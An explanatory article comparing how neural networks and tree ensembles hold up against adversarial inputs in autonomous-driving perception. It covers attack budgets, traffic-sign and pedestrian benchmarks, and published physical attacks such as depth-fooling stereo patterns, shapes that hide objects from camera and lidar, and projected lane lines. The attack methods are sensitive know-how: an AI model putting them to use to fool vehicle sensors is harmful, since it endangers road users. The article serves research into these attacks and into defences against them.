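# Adversarial robustness of neural networks and tree-based models in autonomous driving perception

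## Driving perception, neural networks, decision trees and adversarial inputs

Adversarial robustness is the degree to which a machine-learning model keeps giving correct answers when someone deliberately alters its input to make it fail. Most research on it concerns neural networks, which do most of the interpretation of camera images in automated vehicles. Decision trees, and the larger models that combine many of them, respond differently to small changes in input. Researchers disagree about whether this difference makes them harder to fool, in driving or elsewhere.

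### What perception does in an automated vehicle

Many automated vehicles run a chain of software modules. *SoK* (Khan, Islam and Hasan, 2026), a survey of attacks on vehicle sensing, divides the chain into perception, planning and control. Perception turns raw sensor data into a description of the surroundings. Planning works out where the vehicle is, predicts how others will move and picks a path, and control issues the steering, acceleration and braking commands. Each module treats the previous module's output as correct, so a perception error can lead to sudden braking or a collision. *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (Kapse, 2026) also describes systems that replace the chain with one neural network, which maps sensor data directly to driving commands. The idea goes back at least to ALVINN, a 1989 vehicle whose small network steered using a 30-by-32 camera image and a laser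 range finder.

Perception consists of several tasks. Sign recognition is the simplest to state, since it takes a picture of one sign and outputs one label from a fixed list. Object detection both locates and names objects, usually by outputting a set of boxes, each with a label and a confidence score. Tracking links those boxes from one video frame to the next. Lane detection marks out the lanes, which is hard because road layouts and marking styles vary so much. Depth estimation assigns distances to what the sensors pick up. All this has to happen fast, and Kapse cites a limit of 90 milliseconds for producing a control signal in city traffic at 40 km/h, in which time the car covers about a metre.

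Several kinds of sensor feed these tasks. Cameras are the most common and the only ones that register colour, so reading signs and traffic lights depends on them (*All You Need for Object Detection*, 2025). They do badly in poor light. Lidar times the return of laser pulses to build a three-dimensional cloud of points, which suits it to measuring depth and shape, though *AD²* (2026) lists gaps between scan layers and poor detection of dark or mirror-like objects among lidar's drawbacks. Radar measures range and speed and keeps working in fog and rain, but at a much coarser resolution. Metal reflects it strongly, while wood is nearly transparent to it. Ultrasonic sensors cover short distances, as in parking. Many vehicles fuse these streams, either by combining low-level data before recognition or by reconciling each sensor's detections afterwards.

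### How a neural network turns pixels into a label

A model receives an image as a list of numbers. A greyscale picture of h by w pixels has h × w numbers, each a brightness between 0 (black) and 1 (white), and a colour picture has three times as many. A convolutional neural network, a type often used for images, passes these numbers through a series of layers. A convolutional layer slides small grids of weights, called filters, across the image and computes a weighted sum of the pixels under them at every position. The weights are set during training. The layer then applies a simple non-linear function to each sum, often ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The next layer repeats the operation on the results, so later layers respond to larger patches of the original picture, progressing from an edge to a corner and then perhaps to the rim of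 a sign.

The last layer produces one score zᵢ for each of the m classes, and a function named softmax turns the scores into positive numbers that add up to 1:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(zₘ))

The label is the class with the largest pᵢ. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) write the network as the composition F = softmax ∘ Fₙ ∘ … ∘ F₁, where each Fᵢ is one layer.

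Every function in this composition is continuous and has a slope almost everywhere. ReLU has a kink at zero, but according to lecture notes from Duke University, such kinks occupy a set of measure zero, so an input picked at random has virtually no chance of landing on one. The Stanford course notes *Convolutional Neural Networks (CNNs / ConvNets)* describe the whole composition as "a single differentiable score function" from pixels to class scores.

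Suppose a network with only two classes gives a speed-limit sign a score of 2.0 for "50" and 1.0 for "80". Softmax turns these into probabilities of 0.731 and 0.269. If a faint darkening of one corner moves the scores to 1.98 and 1.02, the probabilities become 0.723 and 0.277. The label is still "50", but anyone who can read the probabilities can tell that the darkening pushed the output towards "80". The gradient gives this information for the whole image by listing, for each pixel, the rate at which a chosen score changes as that pixel brightens. The scores and probabilities change continuously, and only the final step, picking the largest probability, makes the output change abruptly.

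### How trees reach a leaf, and how ensembles combine them

A decision tree classifies an input through a series of yes-or-no tests, each comparing one input value, or feature, with a threshold. *Decision Trees*, part of the manual for the Python library scikit-learn, gives an example using the Iris dataset of flower measurements. A flower with a petal width of at most 0.80 cm goes to class 0. If the petal is wider, a second test sends the flower to class 1 if the width is at most 1.75 cm and to class 2 otherwise. The end points of the tree are called leaves.

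The training algorithm builds such a tree from the top down. At each node it tries every feature and every threshold halfway between neighbouring values in the data, and keeps the split that leaves the two groups purest. A common measure of impurity is the Gini index, the sum of pₖ(1 − pₖ) over the classes, where pₖ is the share of class k in the group; it is 0 for a group of one class and 0.5 for an even mix of two. The algorithm then splits each group the same way, until the tree reaches a set depth or the groups get too small to split. It never revises an earlier split, so the finished tree may not be the best possible one.

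Each test in a decision tree uses a single feature, so every boundary is parallel to the feature axes and each leaf covers a box in the input space. The tree gives the same output everywhere inside a box.

Single decision trees are unstable, in that a small change in the data can produce a quite different tree. Practitioners therefore often combine many trees into a tree ensemble. The two main kinds are random forests and gradient-boosted trees. A random forest trains each tree separately on a random sample of the data, and often lets each split choose only from a random subset of the features. The trees then make different mistakes, some of which cancel out when the trees are combined. In the original design, the trees vote for a class. According to scikit-learn's *Ensembles*, the library's version averages their class probabilities instead.

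Gradient boosting builds its trees one at a time, each correcting the errors of those before it. Every leaf holds a number, and the model adds up the numbers from the leaves that an input reaches. Chen and Guestrin (2016), in *XGBoost*, the paper behind a common implementation of the same name, write this as

ŷ = f₁(x) + f₂(x) + … + f_K(x)

where fₖ(x) is the score of the leaf that x reaches in tree k. For a two-class problem an S-shaped function then converts the sum into a probability. The word "gradient" in the name can mislead. It refers to the slope of the training error with respect to the model's current predictions, which guides the building of the next tree. It is not a slope with respect to the input, and that is the one an attacker would want.

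Adding or averaging functions that are flat within boxes gives another function that is flat within smaller, more numerous boxes. In a demonstration on a course page from the Swiss university EPFL, an average of 200 trees looks far smoother than one tree of the same depth, but it is still made of small steps. *Soft Learning* (2026) defines a classifier f as piecewise constant if a finite number of cells C₁, …, C_M divide up the input space and f(x) = cⱼ for every x in Cⱼ. The gradient is exactly zero inside a cell and does not exist at a jump between cells.

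Unlike the speed-limit network's output, the Iris tree's output does not change as petal width increases from 1.70 cm to 1.74 cm. It stays at class 1, with no indication that class 2 begins just past 1.75 cm.

### Adversarial examples, budgets and norms

An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered to make a model wrong about it when the model was right about the original. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology, NIST (2025), classes making such inputs as an evasion attack, which targets a model already in use, unlike poisoning, which targets training data. *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving* (Yan and Yin, 2025) lists traffic sign recognition, vehicle detection, lane segmentation and lidar perception among the driving tasks under threat.

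Papers differ on whether the model must classify the original input correctly for an altered version to count as adversarial. This convention affects measured attack success rates. Carlini and Wagner note that if a classifier is 80% accurate, an attacker who accepts any wrong class doesn't need to change the input in 20% of cases.

Researchers also limit how much the attacker may change, because an attacker with no limit could paste in a picture of another sign. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, give the usual formal definition, in which an altered version x′ of an original input x is adversarial if D(x, x′) ≤ ε and the model misclassifies x′. D is a measure of distance, and ε (epsilon) is the perturbation budget, the largest change the attacker may make. Researchers assume that a change within the budget does not change the true class, so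 a stop sign with slightly noisier pixels is still a stop sign.

For D, most work uses one of three norms. L0 counts how many input values change. L2 is the straight-line distance, that is, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. L-infinity is the largest change to any single value. They can rank the same alterations very differently, as a greyscale image of 100 by 100 pixels shows:

| Change to the image | L0 | L2 | L-infinity |
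|---|---|---|---|
| One pixel goes from black to white | 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| All 10,000 pixels brighten by 0.01 | 10,000 | 1.0 | 0.01 |
| A 20-by-20 patch, like a sticker, darkens by 0.5 | 400 | 10.0 | 0.5 |

The white dot and the overall brightening are the same size in L2, but an L-infinity budget of 0.02 allows only the brightening, and an L0 budget of 10 allows only the dot. A robustness figure therefore means little without its norm and budget. Pixels all share one range, but a tree may take a speed in km/h and a width in metres, so an ε of 0.3 means 0.3 km/h for one and 0.3 m for the other unless the features are rescaled.

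*It Is All About Data* (2023) distinguishes two common ways to score a model's robustness, error-rate-based and radius-based. Robust accuracy is an error-rate-based measure, the share of test inputs that a model still gets right under the strongest attack tried within a stated budget. Minimal adversarial distance is a radius-based measure, the smallest change to a given input that alters the model's answer. Papers tend to report its average or median over a test set.

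The Iris tree is small enough to calculate minimal adversarial distance and robust accuracy by hand. Four flowers that it classifies correctly have petal widths of 0.2, 1.3, 1.7 and 2.1 cm. The tree uses only petal width, so each flower's minimal adversarial distance is the gap to the nearest threshold, which is 0.6, 0.45, 0.05 and 0.35 cm respectively. With a perturbation budget of 0.1 cm, the tree still classifies three of the four correctly, a robust accuracy of 75%. With a budget of 0.4 cm, it classifies two correctly.

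For large models, calculating robust accuracy exactly is usually infeasible, so researchers estimate it by running attacks. An attack can fail even when an adversarial example exists. The estimate is therefore an upper bound on the true figure, and a stronger attack may lower it.

Carlini and colleagues call norm budgets "highly limited" as a model of real threats but defend their use, arguing that a model that fails against small, well-defined changes will almost certainly fail against more realistic ones. They also doubt that many people could profit from making a self-driving car misread a sign. Their other reasons for studying adversarial robustness apply even without an attacker. If a system fails once in a billion trials, a million random tests have just under a 0.1% chance of exposing the fault, whereas a deliberate search for the worst case may find it.

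### Why trees might be safer

For driving, the relevant comparison is how well a tree ensemble and a neural network hold up on the same task when each faces attacks suited to it. Trees seem intuitively harder to attack because their output is constant within each box of the input space. Many attacks on image networks compute the gradient and shift the pixels along it. NIST observes that images suit these attacks because they form a continuous domain where gradient methods apply directly. A tree ensemble's gradient is zero almost everywhere, so an attacker can't use it to learn which feature to change or in which direction.

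*Soft Learning* formalizes this intuition in a theorem about ensembles that mix piecewise-constant members with others. If a perturbation is small enough to leave the input in the same cell of every piecewise-constant member, the outputs of those members cannot change. If they also agree on the correct class and carry more than half of the total weight, the final label does not change. The guarantee depends heavily on the first condition, though. The flower with a 1.7 cm petal meets it only for increases of up to 0.05 cm, and a zero gradient does not show how close an input is to the edge of its cell. The paper also warns that attacks that query the model or transfer from another model remain possible.

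Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Decision Trees Against Adversarial Examples*, reject the belief that non-smooth trees are more robust than neural networks. Newer results are mixed, and they come from computer security, not driving. *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* (2026) reports that random forests and XGBoost remain robust even under an exact search for evasions, while *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (2026) reports that XGBoost is highly susceptible to a random search that uses the model's scores.

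## Where tree-based models are used in driving, and what they take as input

Tree ensembles once competed with neural networks in camera perception. Random forests classified traffic signs, and boosted trees detected pedestrians. Deep neural networks have since taken over both tasks, and trees are now used mostly on tabular data such as network traffic and crash records. Even with camera images, trees rarely took raw pixels as input. A separate program first converted the image into a list of features, which the trees then classified. Altering the image is therefore a different problem for an attacker than altering the features.

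### Random forests and traffic signs

In 2011 researchers in Bochum and Copenhagen ran a public contest, the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark (GTSRB). *Man vs. Computer* (Stallkamp, Schlipsing and colleagues, 2012) describes its data, which consist of 51,840 cropped images of more than 1,700 physical signs in 43 classes, taken from about ten hours of daytime driving video. All images of one physical sign went into either the training set or the test set, so no model could score by recognising a sign seen in training. The organisers also had 32 people label the 12,630 test images between them, and one especially accurate person label all of them.

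| Classifier | Input | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Committee of convolutional networks | Pixels | 99.46% |
| Best human | Image | 99.22% |
| Average human | Image | 98.84% |
| Multi-scale convolutional network | Pixels | 98.31% |
| Random forest of 500 trees | HOG features | 96.14% |
| Linear classifier | HOG features | 95.68% |

The forest got about 490 test images wrong and the committee about 70. The forest did worst on signs that end a restriction (87.5% correct), but it beat the multi-scale network on the blue mandatory signs, 99.3% to 97.2%. *Traffic sign classification using K-d trees and Random Forests* (Zaklouta, Stanciulescu and Hamdoun, 2011), the paper behind the forest entry, reports up to 97% accuracy for tree-based classifiers on HOG features, and 81.8% with a different description of the image. A later convolutional network reached 99.71% on the contest's leaderboard, Institut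 für Neuroinformatik's *Results*.

These scores depend on the input features as well as the classifier. The linear classifier and the forest both used histograms of oriented gradients (HOG), a hand-designed summary of the edges in an image. With the same HOG features, the forest scored less than half a point higher than the linear classifier's 95.68%. With differently configured HOG features, the linear classifier scored only 92.34%, a drop of more than three points.

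*The German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark* (Stallkamp, Schlipsing and colleagues, 2011), the report on the contest's first round, reports that the team behind the winning committee also trained small, non-convolutional networks on the hand-made features. These did worse than the team's convolutional networks on pixels. Much of the forest's lower performance may therefore have come from its input.

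### Boosted trees and pedestrians

Boosted trees stayed competitive for longer in pedestrian detection, where a model must find people in a whole street scene. The standard test was the Caltech benchmark, about ten hours of video from a car in city traffic. Detectors are scored by log-average miss rate (lower is better), which is the share of pedestrians missed, averaged over nine settings that range from one false alarm per hundred images to one per image.

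*Ten Years of Pedestrian Detection, What Have We Learned?* (Omran, Hosang and colleagues, 2014) compared more than 40 detectors. The Viola-Jones detector of 2003, an early boosted design, had a miss rate of 95%. Boosted trees with gradient and colour features reached 56% in 2009, and a refined version reached 35%. Part of the improvement from 56% to 35% came from training on Caltech's own footage, since the same refined design had a miss rate of 50% when trained on another dataset. In 2014, boosted trees, deep networks and models built from movable body parts all reached about 37%, and Omran and colleagues found no clear evidence that deep networks learned better features.

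The refined detector, for example, slid a 64-by-128-pixel window across the image and scored each position. It computed ten maps, or channels, from the pixels: six for edges in different directions, one for edge strength and three for colour. A boosted ensemble of 2,048 tiny trees, each with three threshold tests, then took sums over square regions of these channels as input.

*From Handcrafted to Deep Features for Pedestrian Detection* (2020), a survey, credits a significant drop in miss rates to two deep methods, DeepParts and CompACT-Deep. Both still contained boosted classifiers. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2016) explain in *Is Faster R-CNN Doing Well for Pedestrian Detection?* that DeepParts took its candidate boxes from a boosted detector, and CompACT trained boosted classifiers on both handcrafted and network features. Their own system worked without handcrafted features. A network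 proposed boxes and computed their features, and a boosted forest decided which boxes held a pedestrian. Its miss rate was 9.6%, compared with 11.7% for its closest competitor.

Zhang and colleagues also came close to isolating the classifier's effect by replacing the final forest with a neural network while keeping the features and training examples the same. The examples included background patches that were hard to tell from people in earlier rounds of training. The miss rate was 13.7% with the forest and 14.3% with the network. Without the hard examples, the network's miss rate was 16.2%, so the training examples mattered more than the choice between forest and network.

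Networks had more room to improve, however. Ohn-Bar and Trivedi (2017), in *To Boost or Not to Boost?*, gave boosted trees more data and more depth to see how far they would go. Gains stopped at a depth of five or six tests, whereas convolutional networks kept benefiting from extra layers and data. The trees also coped poorly with training examples that were a pixel or so off-centre. With hand-made features alone, Ohn-Bar and Trivedi got the miss rate down to 15.4% on the original Caltech labels, and taking account of each detection's position and size cut it by a further 0.5 to 1 point. (Their better-known figure of 9.7% refers to a corrected set of labels.)

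A standard forest also has to be trained separately from the program that computes its features. A neural network trains its early layers by passing the training error back through the later ones. A forest can't pass the error back to the feature program, because its output is piecewise constant and has no useful gradient with respect to its input.

A deep detector described in *Pedestrian Detection with Autoregressive Network Phases* (2018) reduced the miss rate on the original labels to 6.45%. Feifel, Franke and colleagues state in *Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection* (2025) that deep networks have replaced traditional methods such as HOG. Among deep networks, detectors based on transformers, a newer design, have matched and often surpassed convolutional ones, according to *Stereo LWIR-RGB Automatic Labeling for Low-Light Camera-Based VRU Detection*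 (2026).

### Where trees remain

One current use of tree-based models is to guard a vehicle's internal network. The vehicle's electronic control units exchange messages over a shared line called the controller area network, or CAN bus, which has no built-in security, so an intrusion detection system watches the messages for signs of an attack. Colaco and Nadjm-Tehrani, in *Real-Time Evasion Detection in Tree Ensemble Automotive Intrusion Detection Systems*, favour tree ensembles for this job because people can inspect their rules and because the ensembles often outperform deep networks at it.

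Trees are also used in risk models. *Robustness Verification for Knowledge-Based Logic of Risky Driving Scenes* (Wang, Sprinkle and colleagues, 2023) trained decision trees and XGBoost on US crash records, with features such as weather, lighting and type of collision. Models like these can inform traffic management or supply rules to other software, but they do not interpret camera images.

A third use of tree-based models is as the last stage of an image classifier. In *Traffic Sign Recognition Using MSER and Random Forests*, Greenhalgh and Mirmehdi located candidate sign regions, computed HOG features for each, and passed these to a random forest. In *Hybrid Channel Based Pedestrian Detection*, Tesema, Wu and colleagues (2019) gave a boosted forest both hand-made and network features, and got a miss rate of 9.53% on the original Caltech labels. They cite earlier papers to say that boosted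 forests are less susceptible to adversarial examples, but did not attack their own detector.

### From an image to a forest's answer

The GTSRB forest shows the full path from pixels to label. Its features came from a fixed recipe:

1. The program scales the cropped sign to 40 by 40 pixels.
2. At each pixel it compares neighbouring brightnesses to find the direction in which the image brightens fastest, and how steeply. This is also called a gradient, but it describes the image, unlike the gradient of a model's score.
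3. It divides the image into 64 cells of 5 by 5 pixels. For each cell it builds a histogram with eight direction bins, adding each pixel's steepness to the bin for its direction.
4. It groups the cells into 49 overlapping blocks of 2 by 2 cells. Each block holds 4 × 8 = 32 numbers, which the program rescales to a common overall size so that a faint edge and a strong one give similar values. The result is 49 × 32 = 1,568 features.
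5. The 500 trees take these features as input and vote on the label.

The winning networks also started with some fixed processing. The committee's images were 48 by 48 pixels, and most had adjusted contrast. The pixels then went directly into the first convolutional layer, without first being converted into hand-designed features.

With the extra stage, the forest's leaves cover boxes in the space of 1,568 features instead of in pixel space. Each feature depends on a whole patch of pixels, so a straight boundary between two boxes usually corresponds to a curved one in pixel space. The gap between a feature and its nearest threshold gave the minimal adversarial distance for the Iris tree, but here it doesn't measure how much the image has to change.

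### Pixel budgets and feature budgets

Suppose an attacker may change the brightness of each pixel of a sign by up to 0.02. If the attacker brightens every pixel by the full 0.02 and no pixel hits the upper limit, the differences between neighbouring pixels stay the same. All 1,568 HOG features therefore stay the same, and so does the forest's label. The same change could alter the label from a network that takes pixels as input, unless the network's preprocessing removes overall brightness.

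A different alteration with the same budget can have a large effect. In a nearly plain block of the image where brightness rises by 0.001 per pixel from left to right, all the gradients point right. If the program scales each block's features to an L2 norm of 1, the rightward bin of each of the four cells holds 0.5 and the other bins hold 0. The attacker then adds faint shading that rises by 0.003 per pixel from top to bottom, which changes no pixel in the block or bordering it by more than 0.017. The gradients now point mostly downwards, so the four rightward features drop from 0.5 to 0 and four others rise from 0 to 0.5.

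This amplification happens because the rescaling step divides by a very small number when a block has little contrast. Many HOG programs reduce it by adding a constant to the divisor and splitting each pixel's contribution between neighbouring bins. The extractor can still erase some small changes and enlarge others. Whether the label then changes depends on the forest's thresholds.

The two kinds of attack can be written side by side. Let φ be the feature extractor, F the forest and x the original image. An attacker with a pixel budget ε looks for an image x′ such that

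‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε and F(φ(x′)) is wrong

An attacker with a feature budget δ (delta) looks for a feature vector z′ such that

‖z′ − φ(x)‖ ≤ δ and F(z′) is wrong

A result for a feature budget applies to a pixel budget, or the reverse, only with extra information about φ. If φ never enlarges a change by more than a factor L, a proof that the forest withstands every feature change up to L × ε also covers every pixel change up to ε. In the example above, a pixel change of less than 0.017 became a feature change of 0.5, so L is at least 30. A pixel budget of 0.02 would therefore require a proof for a feature budget of at least 0.6. Few forests could pass, because HOG features scaled in this way only range from 0 to 1.

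A feature attack can also be unrealistically strong. The 1,568 features come from only 64 × 8 = 512 histogram values, because most cells belong to four overlapping blocks. Changing one feature without adjusting the related ones will usually give a combination that no image could produce, and fooling a forest with such a combination does not prove that any altered sign would fool it. Tabular data has a similar problem. If a crash record stores weather as a code number, changing the code by 0.3 has no meaning, and changing it by 1 might turn clear weather into rain.

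Adding 0.02 to a network's pixels and 0.02 to a forest's HOG features tests the two models against different attackers, even though the number is the same. To compare them as sign classifiers, a researcher has to alter the image in both cases and recompute the forest's features each time. This also applies to forests that use network features, where the altered image passes through convolutional layers before the trees receive the resulting features. Colaco and Nadjm-Tehrani similarly assume an attacker who alters the raw CAN bus traffic, not the features computed from it.

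## What an attacker can know and change in a driving system

An attacker could try to mislead a car by printing a sticker, shining a light into a camera, breaking into the car's computer or sending false messages over its network. Security researchers describe the attacker's goal, knowledge, point of entry and budget in a threat model. The point of entry largely determines whether it matters if the perception model is a neural network or a tree ensemble.

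### Goal, knowledge and budget

An attacker may want any error, such as a "50" sign being classified as anything else (an untargeted attack), or a particular error, such as the sign being classified as "80" (a targeted attack). For object detectors, researchers usually distinguish hiding attacks, which make the detector miss a real object, from appearing attacks, which make it report an object that isn't there. An attacker may also target depth estimation to make an obstacle appear nearer or farther away than it is.

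A white-box attacker knows the whole model, meaning the layers and weights of a network or the features and thresholds of a forest. A black-box attacker sees only the model's outputs, which are scores in a score-based attack and labels in a decision-based attack. In a transfer attack, the attacker computes the alteration on a substitute model and then tries it on the target.

Driving studies have used several of these settings. *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR* (Cao, Wang and colleagues, 2021) assumes white-box access because an attacker could rent a car and reverse-engineer it, or target open-source driving software. *Agent-OBJ* (2026) describes a score-based attack that relies only on detectors' confidence scores. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) uses transfer attacks because the commercial cars it tests run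 closed software. Those cars show a speed limit on the dashboard only as they pass the sign, so each query would take a separate drive past it.

Budgets for physical attacks are rarely stated in pixels. Cao and colleagues altered the shape of a traffic cone, represented as a mesh, and limited how far each point could move along each axis, which is an L-infinity budget in centimetres. The cone escaped detection in 100% of test scenes with a limit of 2 cm, 93% with 1 cm, and 76% with 0.5 cm. The change in the image depends on distance and viewing angle, so a model's robust accuracy under a pixel budget of 0.02 doesn't show whether it would detect the cone. Equipment also limits attackers. According to *Invisible Triggers, Visible Threats!* (2025), tampering with lidar data typically takes laser diodes, photodiodes or an industrial 3D printer, whereas printed patches for fooling cameras are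 cheaper.

### Four points of entry

| Point of entry | What the attacker changes | Does the type of perception model matter? |
|---|---|---|
| Object in the scene | A sign, sticker, poster or solid object | Usually, because attackers fit the object to a particular model |
| Light or signals aimed at a sensor | The sensor's measurements | Often little, because the data are false before the model receives them |
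| Digital image | Pixel values after capture | Yes, because many of these attacks need the model's gradient |
| In-vehicle network | Messages, commands or their timing | No, if the attacker replaces the model's output or delays its input |

An attacker on the in-vehicle network may also have to fool a tree ensemble if one monitors the CAN bus for intrusions. The intrusion detector's model type then matters, even if the perception model's type does not.

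In *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms*, Nguyen, Lee and Husain (2026) compared attacks at several points in the driving system, using the same two small research vehicles, a JetRacer and a Yahboom, moving at 1 to 2 metres per second. A convolutional network predicted a target point on the road from the lower half of each camera frame, and a controller converted that point into steering. Each run lasted 13 seconds, with the attack active for the last eight. For most of the attacks, the researchers assumed the attacker had already broken into the vehicle's software.

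They tested five classes of attack:

- **FGSM and PGD** are two methods that use the network's gradient to compute small pixel changes. The attack software inserted these changes just before the image reached the network. PGD repeats the calculation several times per frame, so it disturbed the steering and also slowed the car's processor.
- **Man-in-the-middle attacks** altered either the camera stream before the network or the steering commands after it. Altering the commands caused large steering deviations with almost no extra computation.
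- **Denial-of-service attacks** delayed or dropped frames, or flooded the network connection. The frame rate fell and delays grew, but the steering changed little.
- **Phantom attacks** used a projector to cast false lane lines onto the road. They caused large steering deviations without adding any computation.

FGSM and PGD need a gradient, so they would not work as designed if a tree ensemble replaced the convolutional network. Altered steering commands would have the same effect as before, and delayed frames would still arrive late. A model of any type that is trained to follow lane lines will probably also follow convincing projected ones, but Nguyen and colleagues tested only one network. Their cars also had a single camera and no defences, so the size of the steering deviations is weak evidence of how far a full-size vehicle would deviate.

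### False distances from stereo cameras

A stereo camera takes two pictures from slightly different positions. Software finds the same point in both pictures and measures how far it has shifted, a quantity called the disparity. Nearby points shift more than distant ones. For two parallel cameras, the depth Z is

Z = f × B / d

where B is the distance between the cameras, f is the focal length in pixels and d is the disparity in pixels. *DepthVanish* (2025) writes the search for the right disparity as

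d* = argmin C(x, d)

where C(x, d) is the cost of matching pixel x in the left image with pixel x − d in the right one. The software picks the d with the lowest cost. If the surface has a pattern that repeats every s pixels, then C(x, d) ≈ C(x, d + ns) for any whole number n, and several disparities fit about equally well.

For example, if two cameras are 12 cm apart and have a focal length of 700 pixels, the depth in metres is Z = 84 / d, where d is the disparity in pixels. A wall 7 m away has a disparity of 12 pixels. If stripes on the wall repeat every 4 pixels, disparities of 8 and 16 pixels fit almost as well, which would put the wall at 10.5 m or 5.25 m.

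Bhupathiraju, Ishizue and colleagues (2026), in *Illusion of Depth*, showed that an attacker can control such errors. They trace the weakness to the way stereo cameras sample pixels and to their calibration. With simple repeating patterns, and without any adversarial machine learning, they could finely adjust the estimated depth of real obstacles. They evaluated the attack on:

- two classical matching algorithms, BM and SGBM
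- three deep-learning models, PSMNet, MoCha-Stereo and UniMatch
- SGM-DDC, a model that fuses stereo images with lidar
- two commercial stereo cameras, the ZED2 and the Intel RealSense D435

On the ZED2, the patterns could make an obstacle appear up to 20 m farther away or 12 m closer than it was. In a real-world driving test, a half-second attack triggered emergency braking in a widely used autonomous driving framework. The attack also worked at speeds up to 40 km/h in the CARLA driving simulator.

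According to *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026), a University of Florida news release about the study, researchers projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle, and part of the vehicle then appeared closer than it was. A small, well-placed pattern can cause this error. Ordinary objects such as striped fences can also cause it without an attacker.

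The two classical algorithms compare image patches directly and have no trained weights, yet they share this weakness with the deep models. Replacing a downstream network with a tree-based model would not remove it either. Suppose a boosted-tree model decides when to brake, using the distance to the vehicle ahead and the car's own speed. If the camera reports 5 m when the true gap is 17 m, the model may respond correctly to a 5 m gap and make the car brake unnecessarily. A proof that the model tolerates distance errors of up to half a metre would not help, because the attack has changed the measured distance by 12 m. Bhupathiraju and colleagues did not test a tree ensemble, but one would receive the same false distance as a network.

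Repeating a pattern does not always fool stereo depth estimation. *DepthVanish* reports that a plainly repeated patch 7 m away produced an estimate of 7.1 m, and it optimises the spacing of the pattern instead. Attackers can also fit a texture to particular stereo networks, as Zhao, Huai and colleagues (2026) did in *Cheating Stereo Matching in Full-Scale* to make a target blend into its surroundings. The choice of model may matter more against such textures. Attackers can also aim light at the camera. Zhou, Yan and colleagues used projected beams and lens flare to make two commercial stereo cameras report obstacles that did not exist.

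Bhupathiraju and colleagues found that existing defences did not stop their patterns. Their own defence uses similarity scores to detect and suppress suspicious depth values. The University of Florida release describes a change that stops classical algorithms from choosing a wrong match when a pattern repeats, and separate modifications to the deep models. *3D Visual Illusion Depth Estimation* (2025) also found stereo matching highly susceptible to visual illusions. It corrects the depth with general knowledge from a vision-language model, a network trained on both images and text. All of these remedies work on the depth estimate before a later model uses it.

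### Hiding an object from camera and lidar together

A driving system that fuses several sensors can check a false reading from one against the others, but this protection assumes that an attacker cannot mislead all of them at once. In 2021, Cao and colleagues tested this assumption by designing solid objects that neither a camera nor a lidar system would detect. Changing an object's shape affects both the camera image and the positions of the laser returns, whereas a sticker changes its colour but hardly affects lidar, which measures shape.

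Cao and colleagues started from computer models of a traffic cone, a bench and a toy car, and searched for small changes in shape that lowered the confidence of the camera and lidar networks together. The lidar software sorts points into cells, and because a point is either inside a cell or outside it, this step has no useful gradient, much like a threshold test in a decision tree. During the search, they replaced the step with a smooth approximation so that they could use gradients. The gradient-based search hid the cone in 100% of scenes, compared with 9% for a genetic algorithm, which searches without gradients, and 8% for random dents of similar size.

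The main test used 100 recorded street scenes and networks from two open-source driving systems, Baidu Apollo and Autoware. The attack succeeded in 91% to 100% of scenes, depending on the object and the pair of networks. Cao and colleagues counted a success only when both networks missed the object, so no rule for combining the two outputs could have recovered it. Objects designed for one pair of networks also went undetected by another pair about 75% of the time.

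| Test | Ordinary object | Altered object |
|---|---|---|
| 75 cm cube, lidar on a real car | Detected in 84 of 99 frames | Detected in 1 of 108 frames |
| Scale-model cone, real camera and lidar | Detected at 19 of 20 positions | Hidden from both at 18 of 20 positions |
| Cone in a simulator, Apollo driving at 30 km/h | 0 collisions in 100 runs | 100 collisions in 100 runs |

Cao and colleagues did not run the complete attack against a real moving car. Both driving systems combined their camera and lidar results with fixed rules, so the experiments do not show how well the attack works when a neural network combines them. The attack still succeeded 66% of the time against the most effective defence they tried.

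Fusion is therefore not a reliable defense against an attacker who can affect every sensor, and it may not stop one who affects only lidar. *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026), a survey, describes a 2022 attack that injected false lidar signals and compromised all eight perception algorithms tested, including ones that fused lidar with a camera. The attacker did not need to know the algorithms' internals. *Agent-OBJ* reports that objects designed using only confidence scores transfer between perception systems. Fusion still makes attacks harder, since a printed patch that fools a camera leaves the lidar data almost unchanged.

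Adding a tree ensemble to the fused models might make it less likely that all of them will fail together, but only if the trees are still correct on an object that fools the networks. Cao and colleagues did not test such a combination.

### When a wrong label becomes a wrong manoeuvre

In *A Taxonomy of System-Level Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Autonomous Vehicles*, Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Kim and colleagues (2026) distinguish model-level attacks from system-level attacks. A model-level attack causes a failure in the model, such as a wrong label. A system-level attack manipulates the vehicle's surroundings so that the vehicle violates a functional or safety requirement, for example by hitting something. Their search for papers on system-level attacks returned 9,748, of which they kept 21.

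One wrong label often has no effect on how the vehicle drives. A car photographs a sign many times as it approaches, and tracking software can retain a detected object for up to about three seconds when detection fails. Another sensor may contradict the error, or the car may recognize the sign correctly while there is still time to brake.

Only some experiments can capture these effects. In open-loop evaluation, as *AD²* explains, researchers run the driving software on recorded data. In closed-loop evaluation, the software's decisions change what happens next. Using live data does not by itself make a test closed-loop. In *Real-Time Evaluation of Autonomous Systems under Adversarial Attacks* (2026), models processed data from a moving vehicle in real time but never controlled it, so the results are prediction errors, not driving errors.

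*On the Semantic AI Security in Autonomous Driving* (2022) tested three published stop-sign-hiding attacks on a complete driving system. Although the attacks had high success rates on individual frames, two of them never made the car run a stop sign. The third did so only at 10 mph (16 km/h) and failed at 15 to 30 mph.

Those failures were partly due to the attacks' design. *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (2023) found that earlier designs used unrealistic sign sizes and ignored how the vehicle moves. A redesign that accounted for both raised the rate of traffic violations by around 70%. An attack may therefore fail to affect the vehicle only because it was designed for unrealistic conditions.

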